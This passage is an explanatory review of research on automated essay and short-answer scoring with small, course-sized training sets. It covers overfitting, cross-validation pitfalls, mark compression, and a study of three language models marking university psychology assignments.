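*The effects of data size on Automated Essay Scoring engines* also directly compares the three designs trained on about 50,000 single-marked essays for each task with the same designs trained on about 2,000 essays that two trained professionals had marked. A further reader settled disagreements between the two. The two networks were also trained on the single-marked essays first and then on the double-marked ones. The test set had about 480 double-marked essays per task. The table gives the QWK averaged over both tasks and all three kinds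 of mark.

| Scorer | 50,000 single-marked | 2,000 double-marked | Single-marked, then double-marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature model | 0.63 | 0.77 | not tested |
| Network trained from scratch | 0.69 | 0.39 | 0.73 |
| BERT | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The feature model and BERT did better with the smaller, double-marked set. This is more likely to be because the two groups of markers applied different standards than because of random marking errors, which would largely cancel out over 50,000 essays. The single marks came from an earlier period and were clearly more generous on spelling and grammar, where models trained on them did worst. For elaboration in one of the tasks, the two sets of marks had almost the same average, and BERT scored 0.82 with the single marks and 0.81 with the double marks.

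A university that wants to train on marks from past years has the same problem if the markers or the rubric have changed. The last column of the table suggests that it could train on the old marks first and finish on a smaller set of current ones. The network trained from scratch did much better with this two-stage training than with the double-marked essays alone. BERT improved on organisation and elaboration but got worse on spelling and grammar, so the extra 50,000 essays made no difference on average.

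### Choosing which answers to mark

Teachers who can mark only some of the answers for training can choose them deliberately rather than at random. Zesch and colleagues used clustering, in which a program groups unmarked answers by similar wording. The teacher then marks one typical answer from each group, which avoids near-duplicates in the training set.

Clustering answers by wording gave slightly better results than choosing answers at random on questions from the US citizenship test, whose answers averaged four words. On the Kaggle questions, whose answers averaged 48 words, it was usually slightly worse, although it protected against very unlucky draws. Another weakness is that it tends to put "the solution is A" and "the solution is not A" in the same group.

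Zesch and colleagues also tried copying the mark for each group's typical answer to the rest of the group, which turned a few marks into hundreds of training examples. This helped with the four-word citizenship answers. With the longer Kaggle answers it did worse than the worst random samples, because the groups mixed good and bad answers and many copied marks were wrong. Results improved sharply when they used only groups whose answers all deserved much the same mark, but in practice a teacher would have to read through the groups to find these. The advantage for the Kaggle answers disappeared if checking a group took four times as long as marking an answer, which they thought more realistic than equal time. University short answers of two or three sentences look more like the Kaggle answers than the citizenship ones.

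Another method, active learning, uses the scorer's uncertainty to choose which answers the teacher marks. The teacher marks a few answers, and the program trains a first scorer on them. The program then picks the unmarked answer on which the scorer is least certain, the teacher marks it, and the program retrains. Horbach and Palmer (2016), in *Investigating Active Learning for Short-Answer Scoring*, simulated this on the same ten Kaggle questions. Over the first 300 marked answers, the best version closed on average only about 4% of the gap between the agreement reached by choosing answers at random and perfect agreement. If random choice gave a kappa of 0.60, for instance, active learning would give about 0.62.

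The benefit varied widely between questions. On two questions where about 80% or more of pupils scored zero, most versions reduced the shortfall by between 10% and 24%. A random sample of answers to such a question contains very few good ones, and the answers the program is uncertain about include more of them. On another question, active learning did not beat random choice at any size of training set. Starting with three or four answers, one for each possible mark, worked better than starting with 20 random ones. Horbach and Palmer suggest that an experienced teacher could find one answer for each mark by skimming. The method worked best when the program retrained after each answer. Much of the benefit disappeared when the teacher marked 20 at a time, which a busy lecturer would probably prefer.

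Selecting which answers to mark has worked better for essays. Dronen, Foltz and Habermehl (2014), in *Effective sampling for large-scale automated writing evaluation systems*, used 28 features from the Intelligent Essay Assessor and the school essays from the 2012 contest. Their best method picks essays with unusual combinations of features, such as very long essays with simple vocabulary. These essays help for the same reason that two points far apart on a noisy graph fix the slope of a line much better than two close together. About 50 essays chosen this way typically trained a scorer as well as 100 chosen at random.

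This is a real saving, but the program chose from pools of several hundred essays, and a class of 120 contains far fewer extreme cases. Dronen and colleagues expected the method to work less well for short answers, where automatic scorers depend on the exact words students use. They also advise marking a separate set of essays before selection begins, because a well-chosen training set does not guarantee an accurate scorer.

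### Reusing answers to related questions

A course that changes its questions every year still accumulates marked answers on the same topics. In *AI-Enabled grading with near-domain data for scaling feedback with human-level accuracy*, Agarwal, Moghimi and Haudek (2025) tested whether these answers can replace new marking. Their study provides one of the few recent learning curves for university answers. In online homework, 2,861 biology students at several large US universities explained how a particular mutation would affect replication (copying DNA), transcription (producing RNA from DNA) and translation (producing protein). Experts marked each of the three answers as correct, incomplete or incorrect.

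The researchers set aside 1,430 students for training, 429 for tuning and 1,002 for testing. They fine-tuned BERT on all the training answers about replication, then on the transcription answers, adding 2.5% of them (about 35 answers) at a time. With 7.5% of the transcription answers, or about 107, the model reached 90% accuracy, compared with 91.2% for a separate BERT model trained only on all 1,430 transcription answers. For translation, the model already trained on the other two questions reached 82.6% with only about 35 translation answers, compared with 82.8% for a model trained only on all 1,430.

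The scorer needed some marked answers to the new question. Without any, it was right on 58% of the transcription answers, hardly better than the 55% it would have got by marking every answer correct. On translation it was right on only 21%. In the first two questions the correct answer was that the mutation has no effect, but in the third, on translation, the mutation does have one, so the scorer had learned to mark the wrong claim as correct. About 35 marked answers were enough to fix this.

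The result is promising for courses that reuse topics, but the figures of 107 and 35 underestimate the marking required. At every training size, Agarwal and colleagues also used the 429 tuning answers to decide when to stop training, so the scorer for translation depended on about 464 marked answers. They drew only one random sample at each size, and they trained the comparison models only on the full sets, so we don't know how well a fresh BERT model would have done with 107 answers. In the test set, 66% of the translation answers were correct, which makes 83% accuracy less impressive than it sounds. Errors were concentrated on incomplete and incorrect answers, perhaps because these vary more than correct answers do.

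### Fine-tuning a general-purpose model on a small set

Companies such as OpenAI also let customers fine-tune their general-purpose models, and OpenAI's documentation has suggested that 50 to 100 examples usually bring an improvement. *Fine-tuning for Better Few Shot Prompting* (Walsh, Mamidanna and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 148 examples from an online tutoring system for adult learners. The model had to decide, for each key point in a lesson, whether the learner's answer showed an understanding of it. Each example contained between one and 40 marked answers followed by a new answer to judge, so the 148 examples relied on more than 148 human marks. The test used three lessons that were not in the training data, to see whether the model had become better at learning from examples in its instructions.

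OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, gave credit more readily after fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, it credited only 55% of the points that the experts had credited, but 94% of the credit it gave was deserved. Afterwards both figures were about 75%. F1, which combines the two, rose from 0.68 to 0.73, while the share of correct decisions fell from 81% to 79%. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether teachers would rather miss deserved credit or give undeserved credit.

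Training on the 148 examples raised the F1 of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a model small enough to fine-tune on a single graphics card, from 0.17 to only 0.41. Its accuracy was 57%, about what it would have scored by never giving credit. Walsh and colleagues then used another language model to write 1,000 more examples, for 45 US cents. Adding these to the training set raised F1 to 0.65 and accuracy to 72%. They tried only one quantity of invented examples, and all the models are now old. Even so, the same 148 examples had very different effects on two models, so a vendor's rule of thumb for one model is a poor guide to another.

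### Thirty-two essays

In *Enhancing Automated Essay Scoring With Three Techniques* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a scorer trained on 32 essays per question reached 91.2% of the QWK that the same basic model achieved with about 1,000. The essays again came from the 2012 contest and were written by pupils in grades 7 to 10. They had marks for qualities such as content and organisation as well as an overall mark.

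Choi and colleagues started with a scorer built from two pretrained BERT models, one applied to each sentence and the other to the whole essay. For each question, they drew 32 marked essays for training and another 32 for tuning, and balanced both sets to cover the range of marks evenly. They used the tuning essays to help decide when to stop training and which version of the scorer to keep. Ordinary fine-tuning gave a QWK of 0.593, averaged over the different qualities. They then tried three additions, first separately and then together.

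One addition was a second round of training that adjusted only some newly added layers, with more weight on a different quality each time. This addition alone raised the QWK only to 0.595, an increase that could easily be due to chance. Choi and colleagues think 32 tuning essays were too few to show which version was best.

The most effective addition, score alignment, raised the QWK to 0.630 and required no further training. It counteracts compression by stretching the machine's marks. Suppose that on the tuning essays the lecturer's lowest few marks average 40 and the machine's average 48, while the highest few average 75 and 68. The machine's marks are then 8 too high at the bottom and 7 too low at the top. If its marks for a new batch of essays run from 50 to 66, alignment stretches them to run from 42 to 73, and a student with 52 gets about 46. The lowest and highest marks in the batch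 determine the stretch, so a student's mark depends on the other essays, which is awkward for a university. If one more essay arrives and the machine gives it 44, the student with 52 gets about 49 instead.

The third addition, self-training, uses essays that nobody has marked. The scorer marks each essay ten times, each time with a random tenth of its internal values switched off. If the ten marks are close together, the program treats their average as reliable. It divides the essays into eight bands by predicted mark, keeps the 32 most consistent in each band, and trains a new scorer on these 256 machine-marked essays plus the original 32. Self-training alone gave 0.604. All three additions together gave 0.639, compared with 0.701 for the basic model with about 1,000 essays.

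The 91.2% is a ratio of two QWK values, not the share of marks that were right. Some of the additions also improve the scorer trained on about 1,000 essays, raising its QWK to 0.714 and reducing the ratio to 89%. On two collections of essays by people learning English, the best results with 32 training essays were only 81% and 83% of the full-data figures. One of these collections comes from the TOEFL, a test that many universities require of foreign applicants.

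Choi and colleagues also measured a learning curve, this time averaging the QWK by question. The right-hand column of the table shows what happened when they also kept the best of five training runs and combined four scorers. (Its last entry leaves out self-training, because no unmarked essays remained.)

| Training essays per question | Basic scorer | With additions |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.494 | 0.627 |
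| 32 | 0.599 | 0.675 |
| 128 | 0.675 | 0.718 |
| about 1,000 | 0.720 | 0.744 |

The improved scorer did as well with 32 marked essays as the basic one did with 128, but its advantage shrank as the training set grew. The choice of design also mattered more with small training sets. A rival system slightly outperformed the basic scorer with about 1,000 essays, at 0.708 against 0.701, but fell to 0.421 with 32. Rankings based on large training sets are therefore a poor guide for a course with few marked essays.

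Adding essays on other questions helped only when there were few on the question itself. With 16 or 32 essays per question, a single scorer trained on all eight questions did better than eight separate scorers. Above 64 it did worse, and at 128 its QWK was about 0.04 lower, even though it had eight times as many training essays. When there are very few essays, any marked essay helps a scorer learn what good writing looks like. Once there are enough on the question itself, the others seem mainly to make it harder to learn what is specific to that question. The eight questions ranged from stories to arguments about a source text, whereas Agarwal's biology questions all concerned the same mutation, so essays on closely related questions may well keep helping with larger training sets.

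A lecturer with 32 marked essays would be much worse off than Choi and colleagues, whose 32-essay result used 64 marked essays per question. Dividing 32 essays equally between training and tuning would match the first row of the table, where the basic scorer reached 0.494. The lecturer would also struggle to match the study's even spread of marks. Finding four essays in a top band that only 3% of students reach would require marking about 130, more than many classes contain.

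The lecturer would also have too few unmarked essays. For seven of the eight questions, the pool for self-training contained more than 1,100 essays on the same question. In a class of 120 with 64 marked essays, only 56 would remain, but the published method selects 256. The lecturer could still use score alignment, which needs only the tuning essays and brought most of the improvement, although the correction would then be based on a few essays at each end of the scale. Training and tuning would use all the marked essays, so the lecturer would have to mark more to find out whether the scorer worked.

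## Overfitting and chance results in course-sized samples

A scorer overfits when it learns chance patterns in its training essays. It can then match the human marks on a few dozen training essays almost perfectly and still mark new essays badly. Only testing it on other human-marked essays will reveal this, and if there are few of those, the test result depends partly on chance.

### Forty essays and thousands of words

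Automatic scorers that work from words often have a separate feature for every word, word pair or fragment in the training answers. In *A Large Scale Quantitative Exploration of Modeling Strategies for Content Scoring*, Madnani, Loukina and Cahill (2017) used an average of about 46,000 yes-or-no features per question to score school answers of up to about 500 characters.

A scorer trained on 40 marked essays has thousands of weights to adjust and only 40 marks to match. Training can almost always find weights that give each essay exactly its human mark. It could do so even if the lecturer had assigned the marks at random, so a perfect fit to the training essays is no evidence that the scorer works.

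Suppose that 20 of the 40 essays are good and 20 are weak, and that 2,000 words each appear in five essays but have nothing to do with quality. The chance that all five essays containing a particular word are good ones is

20/40 × 19/39 × 18/38 × 17/37 × 16/36 = 0.024

About 47 of the 2,000 words will therefore appear only in good essays, and another 47 or so only in weak ones. The scorer cannot distinguish "whereas", which happened to occur in five good essays, from a legal term that only well-prepared students used. When it marks a new essay, the irrelevant words add and subtract marks at random. With 400 essays, and each word in 50 of them, almost no irrelevant word would appear only in good essays.

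### Regularisation, cross-validation and early stopping

Regularisation discourages large weights. In a common version, training minimises

sum of squared errors + λ × sum of squared weights

where λ (lambda) is a number that the developer chooses. Suppose a word occurs in five essays, and their marks average 6 more than the rest of the scorer predicts. Without a penalty the word gets a weight of 6. With λ = 10 it gets 5 × 6 ÷ (5 + 10) = 2. A word with the same advantage in 50 essays keeps a weight of 50 × 6 ÷ (50 + 10) = 5. The penalty therefore falls most heavily on rare words, which are the likeliest to be accidents. But in a set of 40 essays most of the informative words are rare too, and the penalty shrinks them just as much.

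The developer also has to choose λ. If it is too small, the scorer overfits, and if it is too large, every student gets roughly the average mark. Madnani and colleagues measured how much such choices matter by testing eight learning methods on 130 school questions, first with default settings and then with tuned ones. Tuning cut the mean squared error of a non-linear support vector machine from 0.72 to 0.34. The error of a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, was 0.36 both times. When there are too few answers for tuning, they recommend a random forest or a linear support vector classifier with default settings. That seems sensible, but every question in their study had at least 454 answers, so they did not test the advice on a class of 40.

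Cross-validation is the usual way to choose settings without setting aside a large test set. With 40 essays, for example, the developer divides them into ten groups of four, trains on nine groups, tests on the tenth, and repeats this until each group has been the test group. Every essay then has a mark from a scorer that was not trained on it.

With only 40 essays, the result is still uncertain. In *Cross-validation failure*, Varoquaux (2017) found margins of error of about ±10 percentage points with 100 samples. Varoquaux also showed that the variation in results between groups, which developers often use to estimate this uncertainty, greatly understates it. One reason is that the training sets overlap. With ten groups of four essays, any two rounds share 32 of their 36 training essays. Varoquaux was writing about brain imaging, but the problem is statistical and applies to essays as well.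 *Validating the Validation* (2019), a reanalysis of models that predict the biological activity of chemical compounds, adapted the same simulations and also found that the margins were often too narrow.

Cross-validation can also fail because of a leak, meaning that information about the test essays reaches the scorer during training. For example, two students may have shared a draft, with one student's essay in the training set and the other's in the test set. A less obvious leak occurs when the developer selects features before dividing the essays. Suppose the lecturer looks through all 40 essays, keeps the words that occur only in good ones, and then cross-validates. The selection includes the 47 chance words, which again occur only in good essays in each test group because the lecturer chose them for that. Cross-validation then gives high accuracy for words that carry no information.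 To avoid this, the developer has to repeat the selection in every round, using only that round's 36 training essays.

Early stopping is used mainly with neural networks. In the early passes through the training set, the network tends to learn patterns that also hold for new essays, but later it increasingly memorises individual training essays. The developer measures the network's error on separate tuning essays after each pass and keeps the version with the lowest error. With only eight tuning essays, one unusual essay can determine when training stops. The tuning essays cannot also serve as the test set, because the developer has already chosen the version with the lowest error on them.

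Some researchers fix the number of passes in advance instead. *Error-Supervised Synthetic Learner Writing for Automated Essay Scoring* (2026) trained BERT scorers for ten passes on sets of 50, 100 or 200 essays and three passes on larger sets. The smaller sets got more passes so that the weights would be adjusted enough times. Fixing the number requires fewer marked essays, but ten passes may be too many or too few for a particular question.

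### Grades that the sample misses

If 5% of essays earn a certain grade, a sample of 40 contains two such essays on average. The chance that it contains none is 0.95⁴⁰, or 13%, and the chance that it contains at most one is 40%. A scorer that chooses between grades can never award one that was missing from its training set. A scorer that predicts a number can in principle predict a mark that was missing, but it has no examples of work at that grade. A lecturer would need 59 essays to have a 95% chance of at least one example, and about 200 to expect ten.

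Dividing the essays makes this worse. Corsi and colleagues used a fifth of their assignments to choose instructions for their language models and kept the rest for testing. All five of the Third-class assignments from Cambridge landed in the test set, which would happen in about a third of random divisions. They did not train the models on the assignments, but some of the instructions listed how often each grade occurred, and for Cambridge those frequencies came from a sample with no Thirds.

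### How uncertain a small test is

Suppose a scorer's marks correlate at 0.70 with a lecturer's. The usual way to find the margin of error is to convert the correlation to a scale on which chance errors follow a bell curve:

z = ½ × ln((1 + r) ÷ (1 − r)), with a standard error of 1 ÷ √(n − 3)

If a scorer's correlation of 0.70 was measured on 30 test answers, the 95% interval is about 0.45 to 0.85, so the scorer could be nearly useless or better than most second markers. To calculate the interval, Fisher's transformation first converts 0.70 to z = 0.867. The standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in z, is 1/√(30 − 3) = 0.192. The interval for z therefore extends 1.96 × 0.192 = 0.377 either side, from 0.490 to 1.244, and these limits convert back to correlations of 0.45 and 0.85. With 300 test answers, the interval is 0.64 to 0.75.

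The uncertainty grows when the lecturer tries several versions of a scorer and reports the best. Suppose the lecturer tries 27 equally good settings and chance affects each result independently. The highest result will, on average, be about two standard errors too high. If the true correlation is 0.60, the best result will typically be about 0.79 on 30 test answers and about 0.67 on 300.

Developers usually test every setting on the same answers, so the errors are not independent. An easy set of answers raises every setting's score, which does not change which one scores highest. If the errors of different settings correlate at 0.75, the top setting's advantage is about half as large, and the typical result on 30 answers falls from 0.79 to 0.71, which is still considerably higher than the true value of 0.60.

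The remedy is to choose the settings on one set of answers and measure accuracy on another. Madnani and colleagues did this by running a second cross-validation inside the training part of each round. Corsi and colleagues tried 27 sets of instructions on each language model. They found the best choice for each university too unstable to rely on, so they made the choice using pooled work from all three universities and tested it on different assignments. A lecturer with 40 marked essays hardly has enough for either method, and may do better to choose one reasonable design in advance.

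### Why trained scorers compress marks

Most scorers that predict a number are trained to minimise squared error, which compresses their marks towards the class average even when training works as intended. If a scorer cannot distinguish two essays, one of which earned 55 and the other 75, predicting 65 for both gives the smallest squared error. The less the scorer can distinguish between essays, the closer its marks come to the class average.

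The size of the effect follows from the correlation. Call the human mark h and the machine mark m. If the scorer has the smallest possible squared error, its errors, h − m, cannot tend to rise or fall as m rises. If they did, stretching or shrinking the machine marks would reduce the error further. It follows that the covariance of h and m equals the variance of m, and therefore

r = covariance ÷ (SD of h × SD of m) = SD of m ÷ SD of h

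A scorer that correlates at 0.6 with the human marks therefore has 0.6 of their spread. For work that the lecturer places 20 marks above average, the expected machine mark, assuming a straight-line relationship, is

r × (SD of m ÷ SD of h) × 20 = 0.6 × 0.6 × 20 = 7.2 marks above average

If the class average is 60, essays that the lecturer marks at 80 get about 67, and essays marked at 40 get about 53. (An overfitted scorer may show a wider spread on new essays, but the extra spread is noise.)

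Widening the spread of the marks afterwards helps only partly. The table assumes an average of 60, a standard deviation of 10 for the human marks and a correlation of 0.6. The typical error is the square root of the mean squared error.

| Machine marks | SD | Average for work marked 80 | Typical error | QWK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As trained | 6 | 67 | 8.0 | 0.53 |
| Stretched to the human spread | 10 | 72 | 8.9 | 0.60 |
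| Stretched until strong work averages 80 | 16.7 | 80 | 13.3 | 0.53 |

Matching the human spread raises QWK but makes the marks slightly less accurate on average. A developer can also remove the bias against strong work completely, but the typical error is then more than a whole degree class. Choi and colleagues, whose score alignment stretches the marks in this way, attribute the narrow spread of machine marks to bias learned from the training data. However, the spread would also narrow with unbiased data whenever the scorer cannot predict the marks perfectly.

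Some of this compression is justified, because very high marks tend to include some error in the student's favour. If two markers correlate at 0.6, essays that one of them marks 20 points above the mean would average only 12 points above it, even with a scorer that gave every essay its true score.

### How errors in human marks enter training

When a marker is too generous to one essay, part of the error ends up in the weights the scorer gives to that essay's words. If a marker's random errors have an SD of 6 marks, the average error over five essays that contain the same word is typically 6 ÷ √5 = 2.7 marks, and the word's weight will be wrong by up to about that much. With 50 such essays, the typical average error falls to 0.8 marks. Training on more marked essays therefore reduces the effect of random errors, but not of a marker's consistent biases, which the scorer also learns.

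In *Using exemplar responses for training and evaluating automated speech scoring systems*, Loukina, Zechner and colleagues (2018) tested whether training on more reliable marks improves an automated scorer. They used spoken answers from a large English test, marked from 1 to 4. One collection had ordinary marks, on which pairs of markers correlated at only 0.59, and the other contained answers whose marks several experts had all agreed on. With about 12,400 training answers from each collection, a simple linear scorer correlated with ordinary marks at 0.64 after training on the expert-agreed answers and at 0.63 after training on the ordinary ones. When the researchers pooled the question types and varied the amount of training data, the expert-agreed answers gave a small advantage at 1,000 answers and none above about 4,000.

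The marks in the test set mattered much more. The best scorer trained on ordinary marks correlated at 0.66 with ordinary marks and at 0.80 with expert-agreed ones. Some of that gap exists because the experts agreed on clear-cut answers, which are probably also easier for a machine to score. Still, the gap is another reason to save careful marking for the test set. None of these experiments used training sets as small as a university class, where one marker's errors would count for more.

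### A literature course

*Home-Grown Automated Essay Scoring in the Literature Classroom* (Uzun, 2018) describes a scorer trained on 160 essays from an English literature course at Trakya University in Turkey. The essays covered nine topics, such as madness in *Hamlet* and greed in *Volpone*, with 15 to 27 essays on each. The course instructor marked them all from 1 to 6, then marked 30% of them again six weeks later. The kappa between the two sets of marks was 0.86, so the marks were unusually stable, but they reflected only one person's judgement.

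The software, LightSide, found 76,168 features in the essays. Uzun kept the 141 that reached a kappa of at least 0.2, to remove those tied to a single topic, and compared six learning methods by ten-fold cross-validation. The best method matched the instructor's mark exactly on 55% of the essays, with a kappa of 0.44. Always giving 4, the most common mark, would have been right for 27.5%. The scorer did worst on the best essays, correctly marking only 7 of the 18 that had earned a 6 and giving another 7 of them a 4.

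Uzun then tried the scorer on 19 new essays about *Mrs Dalloway* and *Waiting for Godot*. It matched the instructor's mark on six of them. The rank correlation with the instructor's marks was 0.25, which was not statistically significant. The mean absolute error, calculated from Uzun's table of marks, was 1.37 marks, higher than the 1.26 that would have resulted from giving every essay a 4.

The fall from 55% to 32% probably has several causes. In LightSide, a feature's kappa normally measures how well that feature alone predicts the mark. If Uzun calculated it on all 160 essays before the cross-validation, as the account suggests, this was a leak of the kind described above, and 55% was too high. Picking the best of six methods would have raised the figure a little more. The new essays were also about different books, and there were only 19 of them, which is a very small test. The 95% interval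 for six right out of 19 runs from about 13% to 57%, and the interval for the correlation runs from about −0.2 to 0.6.

The study is good evidence that this scorer was not fit to mark essays on new books, which is what the course needed. It does not show how well the scorer would have marked new essays on *Hamlet*. Uzun blames the small number of essays and suggests doubling or tripling it, but admits that the course may never have enough students.

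### A nursing programme

*Using Automated Essay Scoring to Assess Higher-Level Thinking Skills in Nursing Education* (Stephen, 2019) used more answers and simpler questions. In 2016, 359 nursing students at the University of Alberta answered four questions about a patient with a sudden severe headache. They listed the health history they would collect, the physical assessments they would perform, diagnostic tests and nursing interventions. Each question was worth one to four marks. Two people, A and B, marked every answer independently. Stephen trained the scorer on A's marks for 80% of the students and tested it on the other 20%, about 72 students. In 2018 another 40 students answered the same questions, and Stephen compared the marks again after grouping them into broader categories.

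| Question (QWK) | A and B | Scorer and A | Scorer and B | Scorer and A, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health history | 0.37 | 0.72 | 0.29 | 0.40 |
| Physical assessments | 0.57 | 0.76 | 0.39 | 0.67 |
| Diagnostic tests | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.71 | none |
| Interventions | 0.25 | 0.68 | 0.17 | 0.21 |

Stephen concludes that the scorer agreed with the human markers better than they agreed with each other. On three of the four questions, the scorer did agree with marker A better than marker B did, but it had been trained on A's marks. It agreed with B less well than A did on all four questions.

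It could be that B was simply a less careful marker, and B was indeed less used to the marking software. But that cannot easily explain the whole gap. If A, B and the scorer had nothing in common except the true scores, A's correlation with those scores on the health history question would follow from the three correlations between them (0.72 for the scorer and A, 0.54 for A and B, and 0.41 for the scorer and B):

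√(0.72 × 0.54 ÷ 0.41) = 0.97

The same calculation gives 0.97 for physical assessments and 1.01, which is impossible, for interventions. A would have had to be an almost perfect marker, so it is more likely that the scorer had learned some of A's marking habits.

The 2018 results are weaker, though with 40 students some of the fall could be chance. On interventions, the scorer and A gave the same category to 55% of students and were at most one category apart for 98%, yet QWK was only 0.21. Stephen attributes this to a known quirk of kappa, which can be low even when agreement is high. However, A and B had the same two percentages in 2018, and their QWK was 0.66. The disagreement expected by chance must therefore have been much smaller between the scorer and A than between A and B. The figures fit only if the scorer compressed its scores so extremely that it put nearly all 40 students in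 the same category.

We can learn little from the diagnostic tests question, since Stephen accepts that it was practically a fill-in-the-blank item that simpler software could mark. In 2018 every student got the same category, so there was no QWK to calculate. The program also seems to contain a mistake. The code printed in the thesis has four features meant to count "MRI", "CT", "blood" and "ECG", but all four count "MRI". Its other ten features count things like words, nouns and commas. If this version produced the results, the scorer never checked for CT, blood or ECG.

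Stephen also made "multiple runs" to find the best model, but does not say which answers were used to choose it. If they came from the 72 students in the test set, the 2016 figures are somewhat too high. The safest conclusion is that a scorer trained on 287 students can imitate one marker moderately well on list questions, for students in the same year. Building it took more than 25 hours, whereas marking the 72 test students' answers by hand would have taken about seven hours at A's speed. Stephen argues that the effort would be worthwhile if the programme reused the questions for several years, but the 2018 results give little reason to expect the marks to stay reliable.

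## Language models marking university essays

A prompted language model needs no training set, so a lecturer with 40 marked essays could use all 40 to test it. This avoids the difficulties of training on a small class, but the model must apply a local marking standard it was not trained on. Corsi and colleagues tested three models on work that students at three universities had submitted for their degrees. Agreement with the human marks was fairly good at one university and poor at the other two.

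### Three models and 761 psychology assignments

The assignments came from only 125 students, according to the University of Cambridge, so each student contributed about six on average. Cambridge supplied 133 examination essays. Manchester Metropolitan supplied 456 pieces of coursework and Nottingham 172, and these included research reports, case studies and reflective writing as well as essays. Assignments at each university averaged between 1,300 and 1,750 words. All the students were volunteers, so their marks may not be typical of their year groups.

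In March 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash each marked every assignment. Data-protection rules and usage limits restricted the choice of models and ruled out some of Google's larger ones. The models received one assignment at a time and no marked examples. Corsi and colleagues used a calibration set of 153 assignments to choose the instructions and work out corrections, then measured accuracy on the other 608.

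The table gives the highest QWK that any single model or combination reached at each university. The other machine results are for an average of the three models, weighted towards those with smaller errors on the calibration set. The typical error is again the square root of the mean squared error.

| | Cambridge | Manchester Metropolitan | Nottingham |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test assignments | 106 | 364 | 138 |
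| Best QWK | 0.616 | 0.345 | 0.420 |
| Mean absolute error | 5.2 | 8.3 | 5.2 |
| Typical error | 7.3 | 10.5 | 6.7 |
| Typical error if every student got the average mark | 9.0 | 11.2 | 7.0 |
| Same degree class as the human mark | 63% | 35% | 53% |
| Share of assignments with a human mark in the 60s | 53% | 36% | about 50% |

At Cambridge, the models did clearly better than giving every student the same mark. At the other two universities, they did only slightly better. Giving every assignment at Manchester Metropolitan an upper second (60 to 69) would have matched the correct degree class 36% of the time, against 35% for the combined models. The models did rank the work partly correctly, which is why QWK was above zero.

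The combined models' rank correlation with the human marks was 0.68 at Cambridge, which is within the range that pairs of human markers have achieved on comparable work. It was 0.48 at Nottingham and 0.39 at Manchester Metropolitan, near or below the bottom of that range. Each assignment had only one moderated mark, so it is impossible to tell how much of the disagreement came from human marking errors.

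No model was best at all three universities. GPT-5.4 had the highest QWK of the three models at Cambridge (0.609) but the lowest at the other two universities, so Manchester Metropolitan would have chosen badly if it had relied on Cambridge's results.

### Weak work marked too high and strong work too low

At all three universities, all three models gave marks that were closer together than the human marks. When the human marks for two assignments differed by 10, the machine marks differed by only 2.5 to 3 on average.

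| Human mark | Average machine error |
|---|---|
| Below 50 | +11.6 |
| 50 to 59 | +2.9 |
| 60 to 64 | −1.7 |
| 65 to 69 | −3.9 |
| 70 or above (First) | −11.9 |

If two human markers would correlate at 0.6, even a perfect scorer would reduce a 10-mark difference between two assignments' human marks to about 6 marks. The models reduced it to about 3 marks or less. An assignment that a human marked at 75 would typically get about 64 from a model, one degree class lower.

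Corsi and colleagues think the language models' marks are compressed because the models learned a typical mark from their general training and stay close to it. Each model's average was between 59.8 and 62.0, which fits this explanation, but the experiment did not test it. The direct cause must differ from the one that compresses trained scorers' marks, because nobody had trained these models on the universities' marks.

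The researchers had each model mark 165 of the assignments five times, with the temperature, the setting that controls randomness, at zero. Claude and Gemini gave almost identical marks each time, and GPT's marks for the same assignment typically varied by less than one mark. Claude put 98% of the assignments in the same degree class on all five runs, Gemini 99% and GPT 87%. The errors were therefore systematic, so a lecturer who ran the same model several times and averaged the marks would gain very little.

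The models also rated their own confidence, but a university could not use these ratings to pick out essays for a person to check. Claude's ratings were nearly always about 60 out of 100, GPT's about 77 and Gemini's about 88, whatever the assignment. With GPT and Gemini, higher confidence went with slightly larger errors.

### Twenty-seven sets of instructions

To find out how much the instructions matter, Corsi and colleagues varied three parts of them and tried every combination on the calibration set:

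- The rubric was absent, condensed to a line for each degree class, or complete.
- Information about grades was absent, or consisted of the percentage of work in each degree class, or added to those percentages a warning that language models tend to bunch their marks.
- The model had to give a mark directly, or judge each criterion first, or choose a degree class and then a mark within it.

The wording of the instructions affected Gemini much more than GPT or Claude. Gemini's typical error ranged from 8.6 marks with the best instructions to 11.9 with the worst, while GPT's ranged from 8.8 to 9.5 and Claude's from 10.5 to 11.7. The best instructions also differed for each model, so instructions tuned for one model may work poorly with another.

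Adding the full rubric did not help any of the models. It changed the average errors of Claude and GPT by less than a tenth of a mark and raised Gemini's average error by 1.26 marks. This is surprising, since a prompted model has little other information about what a university rewards.

A likely explanation is that the rubrics were too general. They were each university's published marking criteria, and Cambridge's condensed version lists qualities such as "range and command of material" and "originality". Telling a large language model that good essays have these qualities probably adds little. The model lacks the lecturer's knowledge of which theories and studies a good answer to the particular question should discuss, and a university-wide rubric does not supply it. The published instructions have no place for the essay question, so the models may have seen it only where the student had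 copied it out. The result is evidence against relying on general criteria, but it provides little evidence about marking schemes written for one question. Participants in Jisc's trial found the tools more accurate where staff had spelled out their expectations.

Information about the usual grades helped Claude and Gemini a little, lowering their average errors by about half a mark each. GPT already marked too low on average, and the information lowered its average mark by another 0.9 without making it more accurate. The warning about bunched marks improved no model and made Claude slightly worse. This is less surprising than the rubric result, because telling a model to use the full scale doesn't help it decide which essays are excellent.

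These results apply to one wording of each instruction. The models also could not include an evaluation of separate criteria in their output, and they might have done better if they had written one before choosing a mark.

### Why averaging the three models hardly helped

Averaging several scorers works when they make different mistakes. If three scorers have errors of similar size, and the errors of any two correlate at c, then

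typical error of the average = √((1 + 2c) ÷ 3) × typical error of one scorer

Over all three universities, the typical error was 9.5 or 9.6 marks for each model alone and 9.3 for their average. This is close to the reduction of about 3% expected from averaging, given that the three models' errors correlated at between 0.90 and 0.93. If the errors had been uncorrelated (c = 0), averaging would have reduced the typical error by 42%.

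Part of this correlation comes from the human marks. If a marker was unusually severe on one essay, all three models appear too generous on it. But when Corsi and colleagues allowed for the human mark, the models' errors still had correlations of 0.74 to 0.78. All three models were wrong in the same direction on 63% of assignments, compared with the 19% expected if their errors were independent.

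The researchers also tried taking the median of the three marks, and choosing the mark to which the models together gave the highest probability. Neither method did better than a simple average. Averaging is still useful because it was about as accurate as the best single model at each university, and a university does not know in advance which model will be best.

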